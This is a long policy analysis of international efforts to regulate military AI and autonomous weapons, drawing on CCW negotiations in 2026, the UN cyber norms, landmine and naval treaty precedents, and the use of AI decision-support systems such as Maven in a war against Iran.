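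The behaviour of the United States is also hard to reconcile with the stronger version of the charge, that it needed the declaration to resist a treaty. In that case, it should have kept the declaration going until the CCW's review conference was over. Instead, it suspended work on the declaration months earlier and still opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations in November, as Jurist reported. Under the consensus rule, a country could block a mandate by objecting, whether or not it offered an alternative. A weaker version of the charge is still plausible, because the declaration may have helped the previous administration resist a treaty while looking cooperative. It would not be useful in this way to a government that did not care about looking cooperative.

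There is modest evidence that non-binding declarations help bring about binding rules. In 2019 the CCW's expert group adopted the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Nearly the same words appeared in the 2025 draft as part of a possible instrument. In this one clear case, wording moved from a non-binding principle into something closer to law, though it took six years and had not yet reached a treaty. Under the same draft, states should also guard against biased data, users' excessive trust in machines, and weapons that nobody can switch off, which the Political Declaration also covers. But many of these ideas came from national military policies that predate both texts, so the overlap does not show that one influenced the other.

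Reliability and traceability are among the principles that NATO members, including the United States, had accepted for their own use of AI, yet both were removed from the CCW text in September 2026. If the United States was behind the removal, it objected to a possible legal duty to do what it had already promised to do voluntarily. That is sensible for a government that wants to keep its freedom of action, and it suggests that agreement on a term in a declaration is weak evidence of agreement on the same term in a treaty.

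On the evening the group's report was due for adoption, Türkiye's delegate accepted the text only as a "technical reference" and said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. In Türkiye's view, even the paragraphs that use "must" only reflect obligations each state already has. Days later, in preparatory talks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria argued that the same elements should now be the basis for a negotiating mandate, because another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia also welcomed the report, but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how to exercise human control.

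All three governments could join the consensus because the text leaves open what it will become. Shaffer and Pollack would predict roughly this outcome on a subject where powerful states resist binding rules. The consensus produced an agreed vocabulary, which negotiators would need in any case, but it did not bring opponents of a treaty closer to accepting one.

The declarations seem to have helped the prospects for binding rules slightly and done them little harm. The main obstacle is that the United States and Russia do not want such rules, and neither wanted them before the declarations existed. A declaration that took a position on the treaty itself, for example by stating that existing law is sufficient, could do more harm because opponents could quote it in every later negotiation.

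### The UN framework for cyberspace

The closest precedent for a package that relies mainly on soft law is the UN framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. It combines existing international law with eleven voluntary norms, confidence-building measures and help with national capacity. Governments built it through a series of expert and working groups from 2010 onwards. The UN OEWG, the working group that met from 2021 to 2025, reaffirmed the earlier consensus reports in its final report. Unlike the REAIM documents, the framework has had the agreement of the United States, Russia and China throughout.

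In 2013 a group of government experts first agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. Their agreement ruled out the argument that cyberspace was lawless, but left open how the law applies. In 2017 another group tried to say more about self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war, but ended without agreeing on a report.

The eleven norms date from 2015. Some call for restraint, such as not damaging another country's critical infrastructure and not attacking its emergency response teams. Others call for help, such as responding when a state under attack asks for assistance and reporting flaws in software. The norms have given governments a shared standard to cite. According to the research institute IISD, the 2025 report notes that such voluntary norms can reduce risks to international peace and security.

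The confidence-building measures include a global directory of contacts, which a government can use to ask another about an attack that seems to come from the other's territory. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* describes this directory and a standard template for messages as tangible results of the working group. The package also includes help with building capacity, since a contact is of little use in a country where nobody can trace an attack. The Final Report strongly emphasized such help and set up a permanent body to continue the discussions from 2026.

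Compliance failed where a powerful state had a strong reason to attack. In December 2015, months after the experts had agreed on the norms, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and caused damage that American officials estimated at about $10 billion. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion, another attack disabled satellite modems that Ukraine's armed forces relied on and cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines. Western governments attributed it to Russia, which denies such accusations.

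Part of the weakness lies in how the components fit together. The norm on critical infrastructure covers only activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so its scope depends on the legal component, and governments had never agreed on what that component requires. An accused state can deny responsibility and also argue that the operation was lawful, and no court or inspectorate has the task of deciding. The directory does not help either, because it is meant for misunderstandings and criminal attacks, and a government that ordered an attack will not explain it to the state that contacts it.

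When the EU blamed Russia for the satellite attack, it could point out that Russia had itself accepted the norms in question. That made the accusation harder to dismiss as a Western opinion, although it did not stop later attacks.

The framework has not led to a treaty on how states behave in cyberspace, and the UN convention adopted in 2024 deals with cybercrime. Governments also disagree here about what the non-binding text is for. Russia has long wanted a binding treaty on cyberspace, while the United States and its allies have argued that existing law and voluntary norms are enough. Global Partners Digital (2025) observed that the final report could be read as the lowest common denominator, and asked whether its failure to say strongly that existing law is sufficient had left "a backdoor to a treaty". On autonomous weapons, however, Russia joins the United States in opposing new binding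 rules. Russia's preference for hard or soft law evidently depends on which rules it expects to gain from, as Shaffer and Pollack's theory would suggest.

The CCW elements resemble the cyber framework more than the REAIM documents do, because the major powers have accepted them and they rely on existing law in the same way. A government that ignored them would probably face less embarrassment than Russia did over the satellite attack, because the record of whether a person or a program chose a target usually stays with the army that fired, while investigators can often recover malicious code from the victim's own computers.

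## Several negotiating forums at the same time

While the CCW's expert group finished its text in 2026, governments also discussed military AI in the UN General Assembly and at a REAIM summit, and Russia proposed taking the subject to the UN Disarmament Commission. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions that deal with one subject, none of which has authority over the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources, where patent rules and rules on national ownership of wild species could apply to the same seed. Robert Keohane and Victor later applied it to climate change and argued that a loose set of institutions can adapt better than one comprehensive treaty when governments want different things.

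A regime complex gives governments a choice of where to negotiate, and picking the friendliest forum is known as forum shopping.

### Why governments use several forums, and what it costs them

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI in general to be governed by a regime complex. They see merit in this because institutions can specialise, membership can vary with the subject, and voluntary measures can go ahead where a treaty is out of reach. For military AI, the point about membership seems the strongest. Rules for encounters at sea need only include the navies that meet there, whereas a ban on exporting a weapon may fail if two or three sellers stay out.

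Having several forums also gives states a fallback if one is blocked. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

Klein and Patrick, however, warn of gaps, duplication and incoherence, and of governments that set up rival bodies when they dislike the existing ones. Suppose an army uses a decision-support system to pick targets. The CCW talks leave such systems out, so the General Assembly's discussions of other military AI cover it. If a software update removes the need for an officer's approval, the system becomes an autonomous weapon and falls under the CCW talks instead. If the two forums have agreed on different testing standards, the standard the army must follow depends on a setting that it can quickly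 change.

The time diplomats spend on these forums is easier to count. In 2026 the expert group met for ten days and the CCW's Review Conference for five, while the General Assembly's exchanges and a related UN conference took another five. That makes 20 working days in Geneva, not counting the preparatory talks, the REAIM summit in Spain or the weeks of committee work in New York. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* warns of "process fatigue", since the same officials often cover UN groups on biological weapons, cyberspace and outer space as well. Fatigue probably hurts supporters of limits more than opponents, because many supporters are small states, while the United States and Russia can staff any meeting they choose to attend.

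### Three forums compared

| Forum | Who decides | Subject | Decision rule | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties, though other states and campaigners may attend | Autonomous weapons | Consensus | The United States and Russia take part but oppose a treaty mandate. China says it favours a binding instrument. |
| General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Separate resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions | The United States and Russia voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI. China voted for it. |
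| Disarmament Commission | All UN members | Recommendations on disarmament | Consensus | Russia proposes it for military AI. The United States kept emerging technologies off its formal agenda in 2026. |

Around a third of UN members have no say in the CCW because they never joined it. They can vote in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can open treaty negotiations in which a majority may outvote opponents. It did so for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. According to Just Security, many major military states want to keep talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW because they have a veto there.

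The American position has changed quickly. When the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, first voted on military AI in 2024, the United Nations recorded 165 states in favour and only North Korea and Russia against. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States joined the opposition a year later. Its stated reason was that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty. This is an objection to the forum itself, so a milder text would not resolve it.

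Russia says it can accept a dialogue on military AI if the dialogue works by consensus and includes all the big powers. It calls the REAIM summits, to which the hosts did not invite it, "destructive". It has suggested the Disarmament Commission as the forum. The Commission fits Russia's demands, since it can only make recommendations and any member can block them. Just Security calls the proposal perhaps mischievous, because American opposition had just prevented the Commission from holding a formal session.

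China supports a new UN process, and used the American absence from the 2026 exchanges to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. Just Security nonetheless expects China to be cautious about anything that would constrain its own forces. China can publicly support a treaty at little risk while two other powers block one, so its position won't be tested until they stop.

Just Security suggests that the United States and Russia might be more willing to engage in a new UN process if they were promised that it would decide by consensus, which would give each state a veto. A veto would do little harm to confidence-building measures, since these are of little use unless rivals take part. For a limit on weapons, it would recreate the CCW's main problem in a second forum.

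### The calendar of 2026

General Assembly resolution 80/58 on military AI, from December 2025, called for informal exchanges among governments. These took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Most states there wanted a permanent UN process, and many had in mind an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join. Several wanted it to focus on particular topics such as confidence-building measures. Kenya also announced there that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

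The obvious next step was for the Netherlands and South Korea, the resolution's sponsors, to propose such a group to the First Committee in October. But the CCW would not decide the future of its own expert group until its Review Conference of 16 to 20 November, dates its parties had set a year earlier, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. A new process launched in October might overlap with whatever the CCW decided three weeks later, but waiting would probably delay the proposal by a year, because the First Committee makes such decisions each autumn.

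Austria had the same difficulty with its resolution on autonomous weapons. In the 2025 version, the UN General Assembly told the CCW's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations" but created no process of its own. The two forums keep each other informed. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* shows the expert group's chair reading out the group's mandate to the Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons and calling it "a carefully crafted formula". Such briefings help states outside the CCW follow the talks, but they cannot make one forum decide before the other.

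The sponsors on military AI chose something in between. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the First Committee adopted their new resolution on 30 October with the support of 171 states. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. This term is looser than "open-ended working group" and suits sponsors who did not yet know the outcome in Geneva, since a dialogue can continue beside the CCW without looking like a rival negotiation.

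The committee also adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons that month, with the support of 163 states (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). In the comparable committee vote in 2025, 156 states were in favour (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW first took up the subject in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years and then set up the formal expert group. The Secretary-General had asked governments to begin treaty negotiations by the end of 2026, so the conference in November was the last chance to meet that deadline in the CCW.

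A Russian objection about observers' rights disrupted the opening day of the talks, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). During the week, a clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within one year, and about a dozen states supported that deadline.

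Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account of what followed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed daily and then hourly.

| Time | What the expert group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
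| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a "protocol", later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
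| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, the other side's concessions on the word "protocol" could not have won Russia over, because Russia also objected to negotiating. The conference ended just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting.

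Under the final mandate, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist reports that the group will draft the provisions and recommend whether they should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide on the form only after the drafting, so they have not yet committed to a treaty or ruled one out.

The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia had said that existing law covers autonomous weapons. The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a glass half full or half empty, quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners were harsher,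 and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments had pushed "the can down the road for two more years".

The change in mandate gives some support to the Swiss view. Under the old mandate, reproduced by the United Nations (2025), the group had to produce only elements of an instrument, whereas now it is to draft the instrument itself. Mandates that use the words "elaborate" and "instrument" can also lead to treaties. In 2019 Russia sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention in 2024. In 2002 the CCW's parties agreed to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions without calling it a protocol, and in 2003 they adopted it as Protocol V.

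These precedents show that the wording leaves room for a treaty, but the 2019 resolution named a convention as the goal, and in 2003 no party was determined to prevent binding rules. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" is probably more serious than changing the verb. The 2:00 text would have required even a non-binding instrument to contain limits, whereas under the final text the group could fulfil its mandate with a guide to existing law.

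Opponents of a treaty can now also object twice, first to any provision in the draft and then to making the draft binding. But supporters have the same power and could refuse to adopt a text so weak that governments would use it to argue that the matter was settled.

### Why 163 votes did not produce a mandate

The General Assembly committee's votes and the Review Conference were only three weeks apart, yet 163 states voted for the resolution in the committee and the conference reached no agreement to negotiate. The consensus rule explains most of this difference. But a vote for the resolution also commits a government to less than a vote for a treaty would. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so at least 65 of the 163 were not on that list.

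For a treaty conference outside the CCW, 98 is the more useful figure. That many governments is a respectable start, though some may want a treaty only if the major powers also join.

### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

Supporters of leaving the CCW have two precedents in mind, one of which is the ban on anti-personnel mines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. The General Assembly voted 155 to none in December 1996 to endorse the goal of a binding agreement. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part, asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when it could not get them. In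 December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

Negotiations on cluster munitions followed a similar course. In November 2006, states at a CCW review conference could not agree to negotiate on the weapons, and Norway announced a separate process. Forty-six states joined its declaration in February 2007, and 107 adopted a convention in Dublin in May 2008.

In both cases a small group of governments set an early date, invited those who shared the goal and let others stay away. The General Assembly did not negotiate either treaty, though its vote on landmines gave the Canadian initiative legitimacy. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours a ban, cites the two treaties and the nuclear ban in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* as cases where states decided not to settle for an instrument that left some of the weapons unregulated.

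The United States, Russia and China have not joined the landmine treaty or the cluster munition treaty. The landmine ban still seems to have had some influence on the United States, which hardly used anti-personnel mines and made no new ones for most of the next 25 years. But the United States had banned exports of these mines in 1992, so it was already moving towards restricting them. It gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons widely in Ukraine. Five of Russia's European neighbours or near neighbours have since left the mine treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports the landmine campaign's complaint that governments were abandoning obligations "precisely when they are needed most".

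Autonomous weapons are a harder case than either. A mine stays in the ground, where doctors, clearance teams and journalists can establish what it did and often who made it. A drone strike may leave no evidence that a program chose the target, so it would be harder to shame states that stay outside a treaty. Armies also regarded anti-personnel mines as useful but replaceable, whereas the leading powers expect autonomy to be decisive in future battles. A treaty among willing states could therefore be almost as easy to conclude as the earlier ones but change the behaviour of non-members less.

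### Whether a second route presses the CCW or drains it

The cluster munition talks offer the best evidence that an outside process can put pressure on the parties to the CCW. The parties refused to negotiate on cluster munitions in November 2006 but agreed to a year later, when Norway's process was under way. The United States had resisted negotiations, but now preferred a text it could influence to one written without it.

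The same case shows how the outside treaty can later obstruct agreement within the CCW. In 2011 the CCW's parties considered a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let armies keep many newer ones. The United States, Russia and China could have accepted roughly these rules. About fifty states, most of them committed to the Dublin convention, refused because the protocol would have given new legal standing to weapons they had banned. Their refusal protected the stricter treaty but left the largest owners of cluster munitions without even the weaker limit.

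Suppose, for example, that an opponent would lose 6 points by joining binding rules and 2 points if other states made a treaty without it, because some allies would stop buying or hosting its weapons. If the CCW is the only forum, the opponent can veto every text that would leave it worse off. If the other states can credibly leave, it will accept a CCW text that loses it up to 2 points. Supporters who value their own treaty at 4 points will stay only for a text worth at least that much to them. A duty to keep records and give notice of deployments might satisfy both sides, but a full set of binding prohibitions would still fail because the opponent would lose 6 points. If an outside treaty would lose the opponent only half a point, which seems possible for a government already under heavy sanctions, the threat to leave would put almost no pressure on it.

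So far the General Assembly has not made a threat of this sort. Its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons sent the matter back to the CCW, and the structured dialogue concerns military AI in general. The record of 2025 and 2026 also gives little support to the fear that the Assembly would draw effort away from the CCW. Governments held back in other forums while they waited for the CCW in Geneva, so if anything the CCW drew effort away from the Assembly. Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" had nothing to do with diplomats being tired or absent.

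Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now pursue rules elsewhere. The argument for leaving at once is that two more years of drafting may end in another veto, while armies buy weapons they will not want to give up. The argument for staying is that the expert group may produce a complete draft, which supporters could take to another forum, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty. However, only three states opposed that treaty when it reached the General Assembly, and the United States voted for it.

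A second set of open-ended talks on autonomous weapons would probably be the worst choice, since it would occupy the same small delegations and require nothing of opponents. A deadline would put more pressure on the CCW. The Assembly could decide in 2027 to convene a treaty conference that decides by vote if the expert group has not agreed on a binding protocol by the end of 2028. Russia and the United States might let that date pass, and supporters would then have to be willing to conclude a treaty without them. If they are not willing, setting a deadline would be worse than setting none, because opponents would learn that the majority does not carry out its warnings.

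## How limits on one system shift effort to another

A treaty limiting one weapon could achieve less than intended even if every major power joined and obeyed it. Armies would still have the military problem the weapon was meant to solve, along with the budget and engineers to work on it, and they would shift some of that effort to systems the treaty didn't cover. The value of a limit therefore depends on what replaces the restricted weapon as well as on the weapon itself.

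### When a limit raises risk

A simple formula gives the net effect:

change in risk = −D(r1 − s·r2)

D is the amount of activity the limit removes, and s is the share of it that moves to a substitute. The risk per unit of activity is r1 for the limited system and r2 for the substitute.

In a hypothetical case, a ban ends 30 units of work on autonomous weapons (D = 30), each carrying 1 point of risk (r1 = 1), and all of the effort moves to decision-support systems (s = 1). If each unit of decision-support work carries 0.7 points, total risk falls by 9 points. If it carries 1.2, total risk rises by 6. Without displacement, the ban would have removed 30 points, so even in the favourable case displacement cancels 70 per cent of the benefit.

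A limit can reduce risk even when the substitute is more dangerous. With r2 at 1.2, the ban reduces risk as long as less than 83 per cent of the effort moves, and if half moves, risk falls by 12. The share that moves is likely to be high when the same people can do both kinds of work, as with software. It can exceed 1 if D measures the number of weapons or attacks rather than money, because an army can afford more of a cheaper substitute.

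The hardest thing to estimate is what would have happened without the limit. If armies were going to expand the substitute anyway, that growth should not be counted in s. Two well-known arms control cases raise this difficulty.

### Cruisers after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers in five navies. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes, did not limit the number of cruisers.

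Navies soon built up to the permitted size. Britain planned sixteen County-class cruisers of about 10,000 tons each and completed thirteen, two of them for Australia. The US Congress authorised eight cruisers in 1924, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1938), and fifteen more in 1929. In June 1926 Japan was building four cruisers of 7,100 tons and four of 10,000, according to UK Parliament records.

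Navies would have built some of these ships without the treaty. Britain had long trade routes to patrol and many worn-out wartime cruisers to replace. Japan had begun designing its 7,100-ton ships before the treaty. The US Navy's General Board, its senior advisory body, wanted a navy equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. The treaty's effect is clearest in the size of the ships, since so many designs came out at almost exactly 10,000 tons.

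Eight years later, the London Naval Treaty closed the gap with ceilings on cruiser tonnage, which EBSCO, a reference publisher, lists as follows.

| Navy | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

These ceilings allow a rough estimate of how much effort shifted from battleships to heavy cruisers. At the Washington conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping or cancelling almost 1.9 million tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and the other governments accepted most of the plan. The heavy cruisers in the table total about 435,000 tons. Even if all of them had been built to replace those ships, less than a quarter of the tonnage would have shifted to cruisers. Many of the scrapped ships were close to retirement, so the true share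 could be higher, but the treaty very probably slowed the naval race overall.

The London treaty then shifted some effort as well. It classed cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches as heavy and the rest as light. Japan built the Mogami class as light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, and the United States responded with ships carrying fifteen 6-inch guns. After the treaties expired at the end of 1936, Japan gave the Mogamis 8-inch guns.

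The Washington treaty also let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Most admirals in 1922 expected carriers to assist battleships rather than replace them. Both Japanese conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A negotiator estimating r2 for carriers in 1922 would probably have put it far too low.

### Warheads after 1972

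The SALT I agreement capped missile launchers at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Engineers had recently learned to build missiles whose warheads could each strike a different target. By the late 1970s the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and roughly ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles, for a total of about 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. Over the decade, the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet number roughly tripled.

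The American build-up of multiple-warhead missiles began before SALT I. The United States tested them in 1968 and deployed the first in 1970, mainly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed on the same day as SALT I, limited those defences and so removed much of the reason for the extra warheads, but deployment continued. The Soviet Union began its own tests only in 1973, after SALT I, which looks more like displacement, but it would probably have wanted to match the Americans under any treaty.

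Both governments had proposed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970, each on terms the other would refuse. The American version required inspections on Soviet soil, while the Soviet version would have let Moscow catch up in testing. Without inspections, neither side could count the warheads inside the other's missiles, so the agreement left them out. Negotiators on military AI face a similar temptation to limit the size or number of drones and leave the software unrestricted.

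SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, would have limited the number of missiles with multiple warheads and the number of warheads each type of missile could carry. A cap on total warheads came only with START I in 1991, 19 years after SALT I. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and let inspectors look under the nose cones of selected missiles.

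### Decision-support systems in the Iran war

The CCW's two-tier text leaves out decision-support systems. The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, has shown how much an army can do with them.

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications on one screen. A commander can use it to identify a target, choose a weapon and a unit, and start the attack, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). In the war on Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all American strikes. The admiral in command said that AI had cut some steps from hours or days to seconds, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated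 U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", a status that would secure long-term funding, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

The speed of the strikes does not by itself prove that officers approved targets carelessly. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. About 63 people working eight-hour shifts could have spent half an hour checking each target. But *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told Newsweek that the time for review was "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

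In an earlier example, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine every target independently.

The most disputed strike of the Iran war hit a primary school in Minab on the first day. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts differ. The mission accused the United States of "indiscriminate attacks", according to *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026).

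Reports disagree about what part AI played. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the site had probably been on a target list that American staff built up over decades, and that analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended the site, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes' summary in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) gives a similar summary.

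Bloomberg's account is later and its sources were closer to the inquiry, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. In both accounts, the records were out of date and people failed to catch the mistake. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike, and requiring human approval alone would not have prevented it.

This is evidence of a gap in the rules, but not yet that limits on one system have shifted effort to another. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone footage, and there is still no binding limit on autonomous weapons that could have pushed effort towards it. The closest test is a limit that the AI company Anthropic set on its own work. That limit allowed target lists, much as the CCW text does, and from late 2024 commanders could use Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven to generate and rank them. Klare reports that the Pentagon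 later barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it.

### Whether the substitute is safer

Supporters of decision-support systems can argue that shifting effort to them would be an improvement, because an officer can still stop a bad attack and a court can hold that officer responsible. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the Minab strike, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* says that some military software can also detect civilians and pause an attack.

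How much an officer's approval helps depends on the quality of the review and the number of attacks. Suppose targeting software picks the wrong target 5 times in 100. An autonomous weapon using it would hit 50 wrong targets in 1,000 attacks. If officers reviewed the same 1,000 proposed attacks carefully and caught 80 per cent of the errors, 10 would remain. If they hurried and caught 20 per cent, 40 would remain.

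But a decision-support system can direct aircraft and missiles that the army already owns, so it may lead to more attacks than a new type of weapon would. The army would hit 120 wrong targets if hurried approval let it carry out 3,000 attacks. Each attack would be slightly safer than with the autonomous weapon, but the total harm would be more than twice as high.

There is some evidence that people defer too readily to software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that officers often do so under time pressure or when their authority to intervene is unclear. They cite two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in which volunteers identified enemies and civilians in simulated drone images. The volunteers changed their answers in more than half of cases where a machine disagreed with them, although its advice was random. The volunteers were not trained officers, so the figure cannot be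 applied to a military headquarters.

Evidence from real operations is harder to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no sign that the technology had reduced it. But the US government had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017 and carried out more of them, so the increase cannot be attributed to AI alone.

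Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the main question was whether anyone checked the results afterwards, not whether a human or a machine had decided. Lewis also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. If that is right, r2 is largely a matter of choice, and a package could lower it by setting standards for decision-support systems while limiting autonomous weapons.

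### Help that also spreads military power

Components can also work against each other in ways other than displacement. For example, help with national capacity may enable a state to carry out an agreement but also make its armed forces more dangerous. Training a government's lawyers carries little of this risk, but teaching its engineers to test targeting software carries more, because an army that knows where its software fails can fix it and use it more.

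Suppose an army makes 100 AI-assisted attacks a year and 5 per cent of them hit the wrong target. Foreign training cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, but the army becomes more confident and makes 300 attacks a year. The number of attacks that hit the wrong target rises from 5 to 6 a year.

Nuclear assistance to India is the standard cautionary example. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. Supplier states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates conditions on nuclear exports.

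Direct cooperation on military AI already spreads targeting skills. The Washington Institute mentions reports that the American command in the Middle East used a tool similar to Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen. The command has also announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. A government that received help under an arms control package could learn similar skills, though neither of these arrangements is part of one.

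Withholding help would not keep smaller states from using military AI. The Belfer Center notes that leading companies have dropped their bans on military use, which lets states license models they could not afford to build. A state that buys a system but cannot test it may be more dangerous than one that can. Donors could limit how much their help strengthens an army by paying for legal training, investigation of incidents and a regional testing centre that certifies systems without handing over targeting tools. Such a centre would still help an army find faults in its systems, so donors might require it to publish its civilian-protection standards and refuse to certify systems that fail them.

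### Export controls during confidence-building

Export controls can keep advanced chips from a rival's weapons programmes, but the rival may see them as an attempt to hold back its whole economy. If a government imposes controls while it is setting up a hotline or exchanging notices of tests with the rival, the rival may doubt that it wants stability. The rival may also suspend the talks because they are one of the few things it can withhold. China has done this over other disputes. It cancelled several military meetings with the United States in 2022 after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and it suspended arms control talks in 2024 over weapons sales to Taiwan.

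The conflict is sharper if the confidence-building measure concerns chips. Suppose B tells A where its military computing centres are and what equipment they use. A could use this information to find out which suppliers had evaded its controls. B would expect this and give A less or false information.

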